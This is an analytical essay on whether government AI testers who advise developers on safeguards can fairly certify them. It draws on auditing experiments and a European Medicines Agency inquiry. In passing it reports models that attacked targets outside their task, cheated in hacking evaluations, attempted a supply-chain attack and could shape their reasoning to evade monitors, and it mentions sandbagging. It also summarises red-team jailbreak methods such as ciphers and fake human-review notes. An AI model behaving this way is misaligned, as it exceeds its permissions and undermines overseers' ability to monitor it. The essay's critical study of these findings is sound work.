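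The most detailed experiment on reluctance to report problems is by de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam (2011), in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*. They sent questionnaires to 300 certified internal auditors in Australia and received 117 replies, 58% of them from people in the public sector. Each questionnaire described Tim, the fictional chief internal auditor of a construction company, whose staff discover a serious breakdown in the company's risk management procedures. Company policy requires Tim to report it to the audit committee, but he could quietly fix the procedures instead.

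In one version of the story, Tim had told the company's risk officer which procedures to adopt and had insisted on several cheaper ones. In the other version, he had only evaluated and reported. His evaluation had helped the risk manager identify suitable procedures, but the managers had made the final decisions. The participants rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 9 (highly likely). The average was 5.17 for the Tim who had chosen the procedures and 7.19 for the Tim who had only evaluated. (The article's discussion of its results swaps these two scores in two places, but its table and its conclusion agree on this order.)

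A gap of two points is large, almost as big as the typical spread of answers within each group. It also supports the SEC's line between evaluating a control and designing one, because the second Tim's advice had been useful and participants still mostly expected him to own up. However, the experiment had no third version in which Tim gave no advice, so it can't show whether evaluating a control and advising on it also distorts judgement to a lesser degree.

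The researchers also varied the audit committee. In some versions it was wholly independent, met at least six times a year and spoke to Tim in private. In others it met twice a year and left most of the follow-up to him. This made no significant difference to the answers, which averaged 6.43 with the stronger committee and 6.08 with the weaker one. A board that oversees a government tester might likewise do little to make staff report their own mistakes, at least if it relies on those staff to learn of them.

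But nobody in this experiment reviewed their own work. The participants predicted what Tim, a fictional colleague, would do, because people tend to answer sensitive questions more frankly when they are about somebody else. Their answers show that experienced auditors distrust a colleague who has to report on his own decisions. This is good evidence about independence in appearance, but only indirect evidence about independence in fact. The experiment removed the fees, but Tim's career was still at risk because the breakdown could affect the performance assessments of the people involved. And because one of Tim's staff had already found the breakdown, the experiment provides no evidence about false memories, blind spots or skimped tests.

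An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design* (1992), Church and Schneider tested whether internal auditors who had helped design a control system became reluctant to find fault with it, and found that they stayed objective. A single result like this can mean that there was no distortion or that it was too small to detect.

The two experiments may not conflict. Church and Schneider asked about finding fault with a system, while de Zwaan and colleagues asked about reporting a known fault to superiors. The accountant could see that her formula is wrong and still dread telling the bank. If both results hold, the problem lies in reporting faults rather than finding them. This is speculative, though, because the experiments also differed in other ways. De Zwaan and colleagues cite a still older study, Plumlee's *The Standard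 of Objectivity for Internal Auditors* (1985), to support their view that consulting can threaten an internal auditor's objectivity.

*The impact of audit reforms on objectivity during the performance of non-audit services* (Brody, Haynes and White, 2014) reports two experiments on whether auditors favour the side they work for. Auditors advised either the buyer or the seller when one company was considering buying another, and judged how likely it was that the seller's stock had become obsolete. Obsolete stock is worth less, so a pessimistic judgement favours the buyer. External auditors gave much the same answer whichever side they advised, but internal auditors were more pessimistic when they worked for the buyer. The internal auditors hadn't produced the stock figures, so this is closer to advocacy than to self-review, but it shows that people can lean towards their own side even without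 consulting fees.

### When the auditor's firm did the earlier work

We can learn little from internal auditors about a firm where one person gives the advice and another does the audit. Joe and Vandervelde (2007) studied that situation in *Do auditor-provided nonaudit services improve audit effectiveness*. They showed auditors papers from a non-audit job that pointed to greater risks in the client's accounts. Some auditors had completed the non-audit task themselves. Others only reviewed the papers, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague at the same firm or to another firm.

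In Joe and Vandervelde's study, auditors who had done the non-audit task themselves applied what they had learned to the audit and rated the risks higher. Those who had only read the papers from that task showed no sign of doing so, even when told that a colleague had written them. But auditors identified fewer signs of possible fraud when their own firm had provided the non-audit service than when a different firm had. Joe and Vandervelde suggest that auditors may be less sceptical of clients their firm has advised.

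At the bakery, the accountant who built the spreadsheet would know that the bakery is careless with telephone orders, and would remember this in December. Her colleague would read her notes without taking this in, but would still trust the bakery more because the firm has worked there. The usual compromise, in which one colleague advises and another certifies, could then lose the benefit of the earlier work while keeping some of the harm.

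That finding would be important if it held for AI testers, but it rests on one experiment with accountants. The experiment also didn't fully rule out money as a motive. The participants earned nothing from the imaginary client, but auditors know that firms charge for non-audit services, and they may have had that income in mind. A government laboratory has no such income, so loyalty to colleagues would have to produce the effect alone.

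### What involvement teaches

The case for letting advisers assess is that they know more. Kopp and Bierstaker (2006), in *Auditors' memory of internal control information*, compared audit seniors who filled in a questionnaire about a client's controls with others who reviewed one that somebody else had completed. The first group remembered significantly more of both the controls' strengths and their weaknesses. Their risk ratings were also close to those of managers in the same firm.

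This is some evidence against the fear of false memories, since doing the work made people remember more of the unfavourable evidence. But the seniors had only described the controls, not invented them, so they had no reason to forget a weakness. A red-teamer who has attacked a classifier for three months is in a similar position, and probably knows its faults better than a newcomer working from old reports would. Someone who wrote the classifier's criteria may have a reason to forget its faults.

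Familiarity with a client also seems to help. Bell and colleagues found that auditors received lower quality ratings in their first year with a client and improved soon afterwards. Among private clients, quality fell again when the relationship became very long, but for companies registered with the SEC, a high-quality audit was most likely when the auditor had stayed for a very long time. A rule that forced testers to move to a new developer every year would keep them permanently in the first year, when quality is lower.

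The knowledge may also spread through conversation. Choudhary, Koester and Pawlewicz (2013) reason that auditors talk more often and in more depth with tax advisers from their own firm, and so may understand a client's tax decisions better. They also present the opposing argument, citing Joe and Vandervelde, that belonging to the same group makes auditors less critical.

Many auditors now use data analytics, programs that search a company's figures for anything odd. In a more recent experiment, reported by NC State University (2025), auditors were less likely to follow up red flags from such a test if they had played no part in developing it. The researchers also found an inexpensive way to make auditors better at using other people's tests.

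Here, involvement in the test, rather than in the thing being tested, made people more vigilant. Likewise, a red-teamer who writes a new set of attacks may follow up on a strange chatbot answer that a colleague running the same attacks would ignore. This supports letting certifiers help write their own tests, but not letting them help design the safeguard.

### How much applies to government testers

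Government testers earn no consulting fees from developers, so most of the fee studies don't apply to them directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the profession's problems to companies hiring and paying their auditors and being able to fire them, but OpenAI can't fire UK AISI.

A developer can stop sharing its models with a government tester, because access is voluntary. The argument that the prospect of future fees sways auditors may therefore apply to future access. A tester that hopes to see more of a developer's system next year has a reason to be agreeable, even if it has never given the developer advice. Separating advice from certification would not remove this incentive, so the incentive is a poor argument for separating them.

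An accounting firm with a good name has a strong reason not to risk it for one client, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners* discusses reputation as a check on auditors. For a tester that helped with a safeguard, concern for reputation can encourage either admitting mistakes or hiding them. Suppose the tester loses one unit of reputation by admitting a mistake now, and ten if it hides the mistake and somebody finds out. A tester who cared only about reputation would stay quiet whenever the chance of discovery was below 10%. False accounts often come to light because a company runs out of money, but a classifier that misses a dangerous conversation may leave no trace, so a tester who stays quiet has less reason than an auditor to fear being found out.

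Another difference is that an auditor checks accounts against standards that other people wrote, which may expose the auditor's own mistaken ideas. A government tester that supplied the criteria for a safeguard has no such protection against its blind spots, as the circular validation of the nuclear classifier illustrates. None of the auditing experiments asked people to find gaps in criteria they had written themselves. The lack of a strong self-review effect among auditors is therefore only mildly reassuring about testers who write criteria.

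The direct evidence on self-review is thin. Reluctance to admit an error has the most support, but that support is largely what auditors expect of each other, and Church and Schneider's result is evidence against such reluctance. Joe and Vandervelde's finding about signs of fraud could reflect either a blind spot or too little testing. The limited evidence on memory suggests that involvement helps, at least for people who studied a system without designing it. A certifier shouldn't assume that past advice will bias its staff or claim that research has ruled this out.

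A tester could find out whether past involvement distorts judgement by running an experiment on its own staff. It could plant faults in several practice safeguards, have randomly chosen staff advise on each one, and later ask both the advisers and their colleagues to assess it. It could use logs to check how long each person spent on the parts they had advised on, and whether they had run the tests they remembered running. Comparing their private notes with their reports would reveal any reluctance to report faults they had found. If the advisers tested just as thoroughly as their colleagues but missed more faults, that would suggest a blind spot.

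The experiment would have to be fairly large. If newcomers found 70% of the planted faults and advisers found 55%, the experiment would need about 160 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each of UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff could make several attempts, but attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so they would provide less information than the same number of attempts by different people. The institute might have to borrow testers from other countries or from private firms.

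## What the testers have said about safeguards they worked on

If advising a developer makes a tester lenient, that might show in what the tester publishes later. UK AISI has published a lot, including harsh findings about companies it works with. But it has said very little about whether any developer's safeguards are good enough, a judgment a certificate would require.

### What a model can do, where it fails and whether it is safe enough

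The bakery's red-teamer could make at least three kinds of statement about the chatbot. One describes what it can do, such as "It can produce the whole gingerbread recipe." Another reports a fault, such as "It gives the recipe away in bedtime stories." A third judges whether its protections are adequate, such as "Its protections are good enough for the shop to open." Only the third comes close to a certificate.

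The red-teamer might also say, "It took me much longer to get the recipe than it did in March." Customers could easily take this as approval of the safeguard, even though a safeguard can become forty times stronger and still be too weak.

UK AISI's website lists almost 100 blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026. Going by their titles and short summaries, nine of them name the particular models they assess:

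| Subject | Posts |
|---|---|
| Hacking ability | 4 |
| General evaluation before release | 2 |
| Whether the model misbehaves | 3 |
| Whether the developer's misuse safeguards are adequate | 0 |

One of the four posts on hacking is a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. The team that attacks safeguards has 13 posts on AISI's site, mostly about methods, new attacks and model behaviour.

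The closest thing to a verdict on whether a safeguard was adequate came in October 2026, and it concerned a technique rather than a company's product. AISI tested whether filtering the training data can protect open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that the filtering was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further. A certifier would still have to decide whether that protection was good enough.

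### "Substantially strengthened"

The most favourable statement about a safeguard that UK AISI worked on appears in OpenAI's September 2025 post about their collaboration. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards of the full moderation system had been "substantially strengthened" while the two worked together.

The post gives some evidence for this. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that beat all the protections at once, and they set off many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably notice a real attacker who tried the same thing, and that the attacker would eventually lose their account. That is plausible, but the testers' experience couldn't confirm it because OpenAI had switched off bans for their accounts. An attacker might also spread the attempts over many accounts.

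This is self-review, because UK AISI helped to strengthen the safeguards and then judged that they had become much stronger. The claim is modest, since it compares the system with an earlier version, sets no pass mark, and implies that the testers could still get past the safeguards. But OpenAI also says that analysis by outside experts "builds accountability and trust in our systems", so it evidently hopes readers will find the work somewhat reassuring.

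The wording is OpenAI's paraphrase. UK AISI published its own account of its collaborations a day later and could easily have corrected any misstatement there. The claim is still hard to check, because OpenAI doesn't say how long a successful attack took in May or in August, so readers can't tell how large a change "substantially" describes.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known trick worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute describes this as a roughly fortyfold increase in effort.

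Time is a sensible measure because attackers have a limited amount of it, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. But the figure compares only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended fields. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some other recent systems. Even on well-protected systems, the testers often found it much easier to get forbidden answers outside biology.

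The report also finds almost no relationship between how capable models are and how well they resist attack. Capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). AISI concludes that safeguards are strong mostly where developers have put effort and money into them.

The institute and developers made some of that effort together. The report says that working with developers to improve safeguards is a key part of the institute's work. It mentions Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers among the new protections behind the progress, and the institute had attacked several versions of them for Anthropic. But the report doesn't name the two systems in the fortyfold comparison, so readers can't tell whether the institute had helped to protect the second one. It may well have, because both systems came out in 2024 or 2025, when the institute was working with Anthropic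 and OpenAI.

AISI leaves out the names of models and companies throughout, explaining that it wants to show broad trends rather than rank developers. This avoids telling attackers which systems are weakest, but readers who worry about self-review can't tell which results to discount.

Past involvement could distort the fortyfold figure even if the testers were honest. Suppose the bakery's red-teamer needed 10 minutes to get the recipes in January and seven hours in July, after the bakery had blocked all the red-teamer's storytelling tricks. A stranger who prefers riddles might also have needed 10 minutes in January, but only two hours in July. The attack would then take 42 times as long for the red-teamer but only 12 times as long for the stranger. Past involvement could also lead testers to underestimate the improvement, because a tester who knows how a safeguard works may beat it faster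 than an outsider could.

The British government has presented the improvement as good news. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says "huge strides are being made". In its review of 2025, AISI puts the Trends Report first among ten achievements. It argues that the improvement in safeguards and the rapid growth in what models can do show why Britain needs this expertise inside government.

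A tester that takes credit for improved safeguards has a reason to find that they have improved. But it could also use bad results to argue for a bigger budget, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious.

### The GPT-6 Astra system card

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, has two passages on tests by UK AISI, but neither concerns the biological safeguards that UK AISI had helped OpenAI strengthen a year earlier. The card's main body doesn't mention CAISI.

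In the first set of tests, the institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation to see whether it would stay within the limits of its task. Astra attacked outside software providers unrelated to the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real situation. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging research on AI safety.

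The second passage is about whether people could supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought. When UK AISI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, Astra followed them 93% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 48%. A model with that much control over its written reasoning could more easily hide something from a monitor. But the institute had limited time and didn't test directly whether Astra could evade one. According to OpenAI, the institute therefore "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

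A research body can reasonably say that when it has run out of time, but a certifier couldn't issue a certificate on that basis.

For misuse safeguards, the card gives results from other outside testers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. UK AISI may have attacked these safeguards too, but the card reports no results from any such attack.

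Private testers also face the problem of past involvement. OpenAI says the four organisations have worked with it over several launches, which lets them learn its policies, criteria and safeguards. It also asks them to share their attacks so that it can fix the faults they reveal. A private firm that did this for years could become as closely involved as UK AISI.

Several outsiders described the chatbot, but the card's verdict on whether the safeguards were adequate comes from OpenAI. The company's leadership decided they were sufficient for a public launch, after a recommendation from its own Safety Advisory Group. Both relied on an internal report, which the card only summarizes.

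### Who controls publication

Government testers often depend on developers to make their findings public. The table shows who judged and who published in the main cases.

| Statement | Whose judgement | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological safeguards became substantially stronger | UK AISI | OpenAI |
| A jailbreak took 10 minutes on one system and over seven hours on another | UK AISI | UK AISI |
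| The nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of harmful test prompts | Anthropic and the NNSA | Anthropic |
| Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring | UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Astra attacked targets outside its task in simulations | UK AISI | OpenAI, then UK AISI |
| Astra's safeguards are sufficient for launch | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Suppose a tester judges ten developers fairly and finds that five have improved their safeguards. If each developer decides whether to publish the tester's assessment, readers may see five favourable assessments and no unfavourable ones. The tester will look lenient despite having judged fairly, and developers in general will look safer than they are. Praise from a tester in a developer's own document is therefore weak evidence about both the safeguard and the tester.

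The Astra card is better than this because OpenAI included unflattering findings about itself. The card describes UK AISI's work in the third person and doesn't say who drafted those passages. The institute probably influenced them somewhat, since OpenAI had little reason of its own to stress how much the testers had left undone.

On 28 September, 25 days after the card, UK AISI published a separate post about Astra's out-of-scope attacks. In the post's summary on its website, AISI says Astra carries out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. AISI makes no such comparison in its passage in the card, and OpenAI says in its overview there that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

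Both statements can be true, because OpenAI based its statement on a much wider range of tests. The institute was also still running experiments when the card came out, so it may not have had the comparison ready. But anyone who read only the card would not have seen the comparison.

American testers are in a weaker position. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the public knows the nuclear classifier's scores only because Anthropic released them. If these testers disagreed with a developer's account of their joint work, outsiders might never find out.

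### What the harsh findings show

UK AISI has published many findings that developers would not have advertised. By the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. AISI said the forbidden information it obtained with these jailbreaks was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and in September it published the findings about Astra.

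AISI also disclosed a failure in its own work, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine test of hacking ability. It published an incident report, then described how it was making its test environment more secure. In October it examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on).

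The list includes faults in products from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies UK AISI has worked with most closely and whose goodwill it depends on for access. A tester that simply wanted to please developers would not have published all this. So the crudest version of the worry, that testers stop criticising companies they help, looks wrong for this institute.

But these are mostly faults in other people's work, and the self-review threat concerns the tester's own contribution. A red-teamer who can't see the flaws in a filter they recommended may still find flaws in everything else as well as an unbiased colleague would. The jailbreaks they report in systems they didn't advise on therefore don't show whether they can assess their own work impartially.

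Reports on repairs that the tester had proposed would be far more useful, but the Trends Report, OpenAI's post and the Astra card do not report how well any specific repair suggested by UK AISI worked. The institute was still finding ways past OpenAI's safeguards late in their collaboration, after months of helping to improve them. This is mildly reassuring, although the weaknesses may have been in parts it had not advised on.

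The incident report is the closest UK AISI has come to publicly reviewing a mistake of its own, and it counts against the idea that the institute hides its failures. But the people and organisations affected might have noticed the attacks and complained, so staying silent about them would have been riskier than staying silent about a poor filter.

A fairer test would have two testers attack the same safeguards when only one of them had advised the developer. Suppose the adviser takes six hours to get past a safeguard and the outsider takes two. The outsider may be more skilled, so both should also attack a safeguard that neither advised on. If they each take three hours on that one, the adviser is slower only on the safeguard it advised on.

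UK AISI knows which systems it advised on and how long its attacks took, which is half of the data needed for a comparison with outside testers. None of the documents discussed here makes that comparison. Even if UK AISI were slower than the outsiders, the reason might be that the developer had already blocked its best attacks.

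## Does advisory work disqualify a certifier?

Neither the experiments on auditors nor the testers' own publications settle whether advising on a safeguard makes a tester a worse judge of it. A legislature or a treaty conference that wanted certificates would have to decide without knowing. The argument for keeping advisers out has four premises:

1. A certificate for a safeguard must include a judgement that the safeguard is adequate.
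2. If a tester advised on the safeguard, its own contributions are part of what it would judge.
3. Assessors judge their own contributions less reliably than other people's.
4. Relying parties can't detect or correct the resulting mistakes.

Therefore, a tester that advised on a safeguard should not certify it.

The conclusion covers only safeguards the certifier has worked on, so it doesn't stop the bakery's red-teamer from certifying the fudge shop's chatbot, which they have never worked on. It also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that someone else would judge the safeguard better. That assumption may be false, because an adviser with a mild bias could still be the best judge available.

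### Certifying only what the model can do

Testers could avoid reviewing their own advice by certifying only claims that don't depend on safeguards. Suppose the bakery never gave its chatbot the gingerbread recipe. The red-teamer could certify that the chatbot doesn't know it, and their advice on the classifier wouldn't affect that finding. Government testers could do something similar with versions of AI models without safeguards, like those Anthropic gave them.

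Certifying only the unprotected model is enough if that model turns out to be harmless. If it can give real help with a weapon, the tester can certify only that it is dangerous, and other governments will want to know whether the safeguards work. As models improve, fewer of the leading ones are likely to be harmless without safeguards.

Showing that a model is harmless is also hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI developers, warns auditors about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. A tester that finds no dangerous ability therefore has to judge whether it looked hard enough.

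In a better version of the objection, the certificate would still cover the safeguards, but the tester would not judge whether they are adequate. A legislature could decide that a safeguard passes if skilled attackers find no universal jailbreak in 400 hours, and the tester would only report whether they found one. This leaves much less room for bias, but somebody still has to judge whether the attacks were good enough, because an hour spent repeating old tricks would count the same as an hour spent inventing new ones. A tester that had advised on the safeguards would be judging attacks aimed partly at its own ideas.

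### Safeguards that keep changing

AI developers change their safeguards often, so by the time a tester certifies a classifier, it may no longer contain anything the tester suggested. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower grade after any material change.

Some of the testers' contributions disappear when developers redesign a safeguard. Government red-teamers found that they could get past Anthropic's early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this weakness, but a later classifier with a different design might contain nothing from the patch.

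A tester's ideas can last longer than the code that implements them. The red-teamers also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, and Anthropic responded by improving its detection to recognise such content however an attacker encoded it. If a tester had recommended that goal, instead of only reporting the ciphers, its recommendation could still apply after several complete rewrites of the classifier. The NNSA's nuclear indicators could likewise stay in use however many times the classifiers that apply them are replaced.

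Rapid change also helps less if the tester keeps advising. Suppose the red-teamer supplied a fifth of the ideas in the bakery's first classifier, and each new version replaces 30% of the old one. If the red-teamer leaves after the first version, their share falls to about 5% after four more versions (0.2 × 0.7⁴). If they stay and supply a fifth of the new ideas each time, their share remains a fifth, even if each version replaces 90% of the last. Nobody can measure shares of a design this exactly, but whatever the numbers, turnover gradually removes a former adviser's share and not the share of someone who keeps contributing. If their feedback to Anthropic counted as advice, CAISI and UK AISI were current advisers for about a year.

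Someone would also have to decide when a tester's past advice no longer matters. Brundage and colleagues point out that experts don't yet agree on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification, and agreeing on when advice has stopped mattering would be at least as hard. The tester knows the most about its own advice but would be an awkward choice to make that decision.

### Testers who gain by breaking things

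Government red-teamers may seem unlikely to be lenient. Breaking a well-known safeguard earns them their colleagues' admiration and perhaps press coverage. They also don't charge developers, so they have no fees to lose, whereas an auditor who rejects a client's accounts may lose the client.

How much credit red-teamers get for breaking a safeguard depends on whose work it is. A red-teamer who gets a bakery's chatbot to reveal its recipe in a lullaby looks clever, but also looks careless if the chatbot did so because a filter they had recommended ignores songs. Even red-teamers who enjoy breaking things can have blind spots, because nobody can attack a weakness they haven't thought of.

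A red-teamer acting as certifier could be too harsh on other people's designs and too gentle on their own, and these biases wouldn't cancel out. The red-teamer would pass developers who followed their advice and fail developers who solved the same problem another way. Developers would soon learn to ask the certifier what to build, which would worsen the self-review threat and discourage new designs.

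A tester that charges no fee may still have something to lose, since it may want to keep its access, a risk that Brundage and colleagues also note. In September 2026 UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" enabled it to test a range of advanced models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support, as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes. OpenAI may simply want better tests, and the request is not improper, but it could still give CAISI a financial reason to please the company.

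These pressures don't come from having given advice, so they aren't evidence that assessors misjudge their own contributions. That claim still rests on a few experiments with accountants, and someone who finds the experiments unconvincing could reasonably support letting advisers certify.

Defenders of the argument can still appeal to independence in appearance. A certificate is useless if its intended users don't believe it, so reasonable suspicion might be enough to disqualify an adviser from certifying.

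### Disclosing the conflict

A tester could disclose in its certificate that it advised on the classifier. Readers could then give the verdict less weight.

But they wouldn't know how much less weight to give it. Suppose 100 bakeries apply for certificates and 70 of them have adequate protections. An impartial certifier passes those 70 and wrongly passes three others, so about one certificate in 24 is wrong. A certifier who has advised all the bakeries passes the same 70 and wrongly passes 12 others, so about one in seven is wrong. A chocolate maker who reads the disclosure can't tell whether the certifier wrongly passed three bakeries or 12. Even if it correctly guesses 12, it doesn't know which 12, and it still has to decide whether to trust a particular bakery with its recipes.

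Disclosure also penalises good advisers. If the adviser had wrongly passed only three bakeries, readers who discounted its certificates would turn away sound bakeries.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of overseeing AI and argues that disclosure works only when the people who receive the information can use it. For example, American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it, so mandatory disclosure would largely solve the problem. Rost argues that the newest AI models are harder to assess because some can detect a test and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's internal data doesn't reveal what it would do otherwise. He rated all six cases himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He also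 writes about the secrecy of AI systems, whereas a certificate raises the further problem of a tester's possible bias. His distinction still applies to certificates, because a foreign ministry that learns that the NNSA wrote a classifier's criteria can't make much use of this fact without nuclear experts who can examine the criteria.

Disclosure would help such experts decide which parts to check first, but somebody other than the adviser still has to do the checking.

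### Independent but ignorant

If a tester can learn enough to judge a safeguard only through close collaboration, a certifier that kept its distance would be independent but would know too little to judge it. This is an objection to the assumption missing from the four premises.

Anthropic's experience gives some support for close collaboration between testers and developers. The company writes that single evaluations are useful, but sustained collaboration lets outside teams develop deep expertise and find more complex weaknesses. For example, government red-teamers split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent within a longer passage, a method they had tailored to Anthropic's defences. Testers who didn't know those defences might never have tried it.

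Bias has to be fairly bad before ignorance is preferable. Suppose an adviser finds 80% of the serious faults in other people's work but only 50% of those in its own, and a newcomer finds 60% of all of them. If a share *s* of the serious faults lie in the parts that the adviser contributed, the adviser finds:

80% − 30% × *s*

The adviser therefore does better than the newcomer unless more than two-thirds of the serious faults are in the parts it advised on. That is unlikely for a tester that suggested one filter among many, but quite possible for the NNSA, whose indicators define what the whole nuclear classifier detects.

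The comparison changes if the newcomer can learn about the system without advising on it. If good access raises the newcomer's rate from 60% to 75%, the adviser does worse as soon as more than a sixth of the faults are its own. (All of these rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

The testers' access to Anthropic's systems did not require them to recommend anything, which suggests that a newcomer could learn a lot from similar access without giving advice. They also learned by attacking the system for months, and a certifier could do that too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access of this kind, including interviews with staff and information about how developers train their models, while keeping strict boundaries between audits and consulting. If that combination is feasible, a certifier can understand a safeguard without helping to design it, and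 the objection is mistaken.

Separating advice from certification may make developers less candid. A company has good reason to show a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses, as Anthropic did, to a body that will help fix them, but much less reason to show it to one that may refuse it a certificate. While access is voluntary, developers may grant it in exchange for advice, and a tester that stopped advising might find them less forthcoming. A law requiring developers to hand over the record would considerably weaken this objection to separation, although it couldn't make engineers talk freely.

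### A regulator that advises and assesses

Regulators in other fields both advise companies and assess their products, so perhaps AI testers can too. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a good example because an official inquiry examined this overlap. The agency evaluates new medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission uses the agency's opinion to decide whether to authorise them. EU law also requires the agency to advise companies on the trials they need to run. In 2017 it was receiving 500 to 600 requests for scientific advice a year, according to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*.

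Two experts, called coordinators, lead the work on each piece of advice. When the company later applies to sell the medicine, two experts called rapporteurs lead the evaluation, and the same person could serve in both roles. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* reports that in about 10% of the evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the rapporteurs had earlier been a coordinator, and that in one case each year both had.

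Emily O'Reilly opened the inquiry on her own initiative in July 2017, when she was European Ombudsman, the official who investigates how EU bodies behave. Her staff asked whether the agency had a "firewall" between advice and evaluation, so that the people who decided on an application could look at it with fresh eyes. She didn't object to the advice itself, which can spare patients from useless trials.

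The agency already used different members of its own staff for the two stages, but it defended the overlap among outside experts. It argued that qualified people are scarce in some fields, that committees, not individuals, make the decisions, and that its advice binds neither the company nor the agency. Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement* reported that the agency's executive director, Guido Rasi, had also argued that early contact gives later assessors an overview of a product and makes their work more efficient. This is close to the claim that AI testers need to collaborate with developers to judge their safeguards.

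The agency also had a statistic in favour of its advice. Among companies that followed it, 15% failed to get their medicine approved, compared with 25% of all applicants. The 25% includes the companies that followed the advice, so the failure rate among the other applicants must have been higher still. The advice could have lowered the failure rate by improving trials, but assessors could also have favoured trials designed their way, or well-run companies could have been more likely to follow advice. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and similar figures for AI developers who followed a tester's suggestions wouldn't either.

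Outsiders disagreed about the overlap. Most national regulators and drug companies thought the existing protections were adequate. CPME (2019), which represents European doctors, wanted to bar people who had taken part in the early advice from serving as rapporteurs. The European Patients' Forum wanted the agency to separate the roles as far as feasible but accepted that this would sometimes be impossible.

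O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019. She accepted that advising on a trial differs from judging its results, but she thought it natural for people who have given specific advice to be reluctant to change their view. She was also unimpressed by the defence that committees decide, because the coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts that the committees discuss. She suggested that the agency should:

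- separate advisers from evaluators "to the greatest extent possible"
- consider an expert's earlier advisory role before appointing them as a rapporteur
- make sure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had no prominent part in the advice
- publish its reasons whenever it had no choice but to appoint an adviser
- attach a log of the early contacts, with the experts' names, to its public report on the medicine

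In November 2019 the agency largely agreed to separate advice from evaluation. According to Hogan Lovells' *EMA to introduce measures to counteract perceived bias in pre-submission activities*, the agency said that experts who had advised on a medicine would not, as far as possible, later act as its rapporteurs. It would also record each expert's prominent advisory roles and consult the record when making appointments. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that Rasi kept an exception for cases where the agency needs an adviser's particular expertise. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials had described O'Reilly's decision as a middle course that left the agency little to do. That seems fair, since nine in ten evaluations already had no overlap between advisers and evaluators. O'Reilly didn't test whether experts who held both roles had approved worse medicines, so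 her inquiry can't show whether they were biased, or by how much.

The EMA shows that an organisation can sometimes assess what it advised on. But it advises companies on how to gather evidence, and doesn't help invent the medicine. If a drug doesn't work, a well-designed trial will probably show this no matter who suggested the design, because the results come from patients. The main committee at the time had members nominated by 30 governments, so one reluctant expert could be outvoted. Companies also need the agency's approval to sell many new medicines, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill for information.

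UK AISI has none of these protections. The EMA's example gives some support for letting UK AISI advise on evidence and later certify with different staff, especially if UK AISI acquired legal powers and an outside committee. The example gives almost no support for letting the NNSA certify a classifier that applies the NNSA's own criteria.

### A certificate for a rival state

National regulators in Europe largely trust one another, but a treaty on AI might have to work between states that don't. Suppose the United States and China agree that their models must not help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, and CAISI certifies that an American model's safeguards meet the requirement. A Chinese official would have to decide whether to accept the certificate, knowing that CAISI had advised on the safeguards.

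The official would probably refuse the certificate, but perhaps not because of the advice. A different American agency that issued the same certificate without ever having spoken to the developer would still work for a government that wants its companies to succeed. If that agency were as close to the White House as CAISI, the official would also wonder who had approved the wording. Separating advice from certification would do little to reduce these suspicions.

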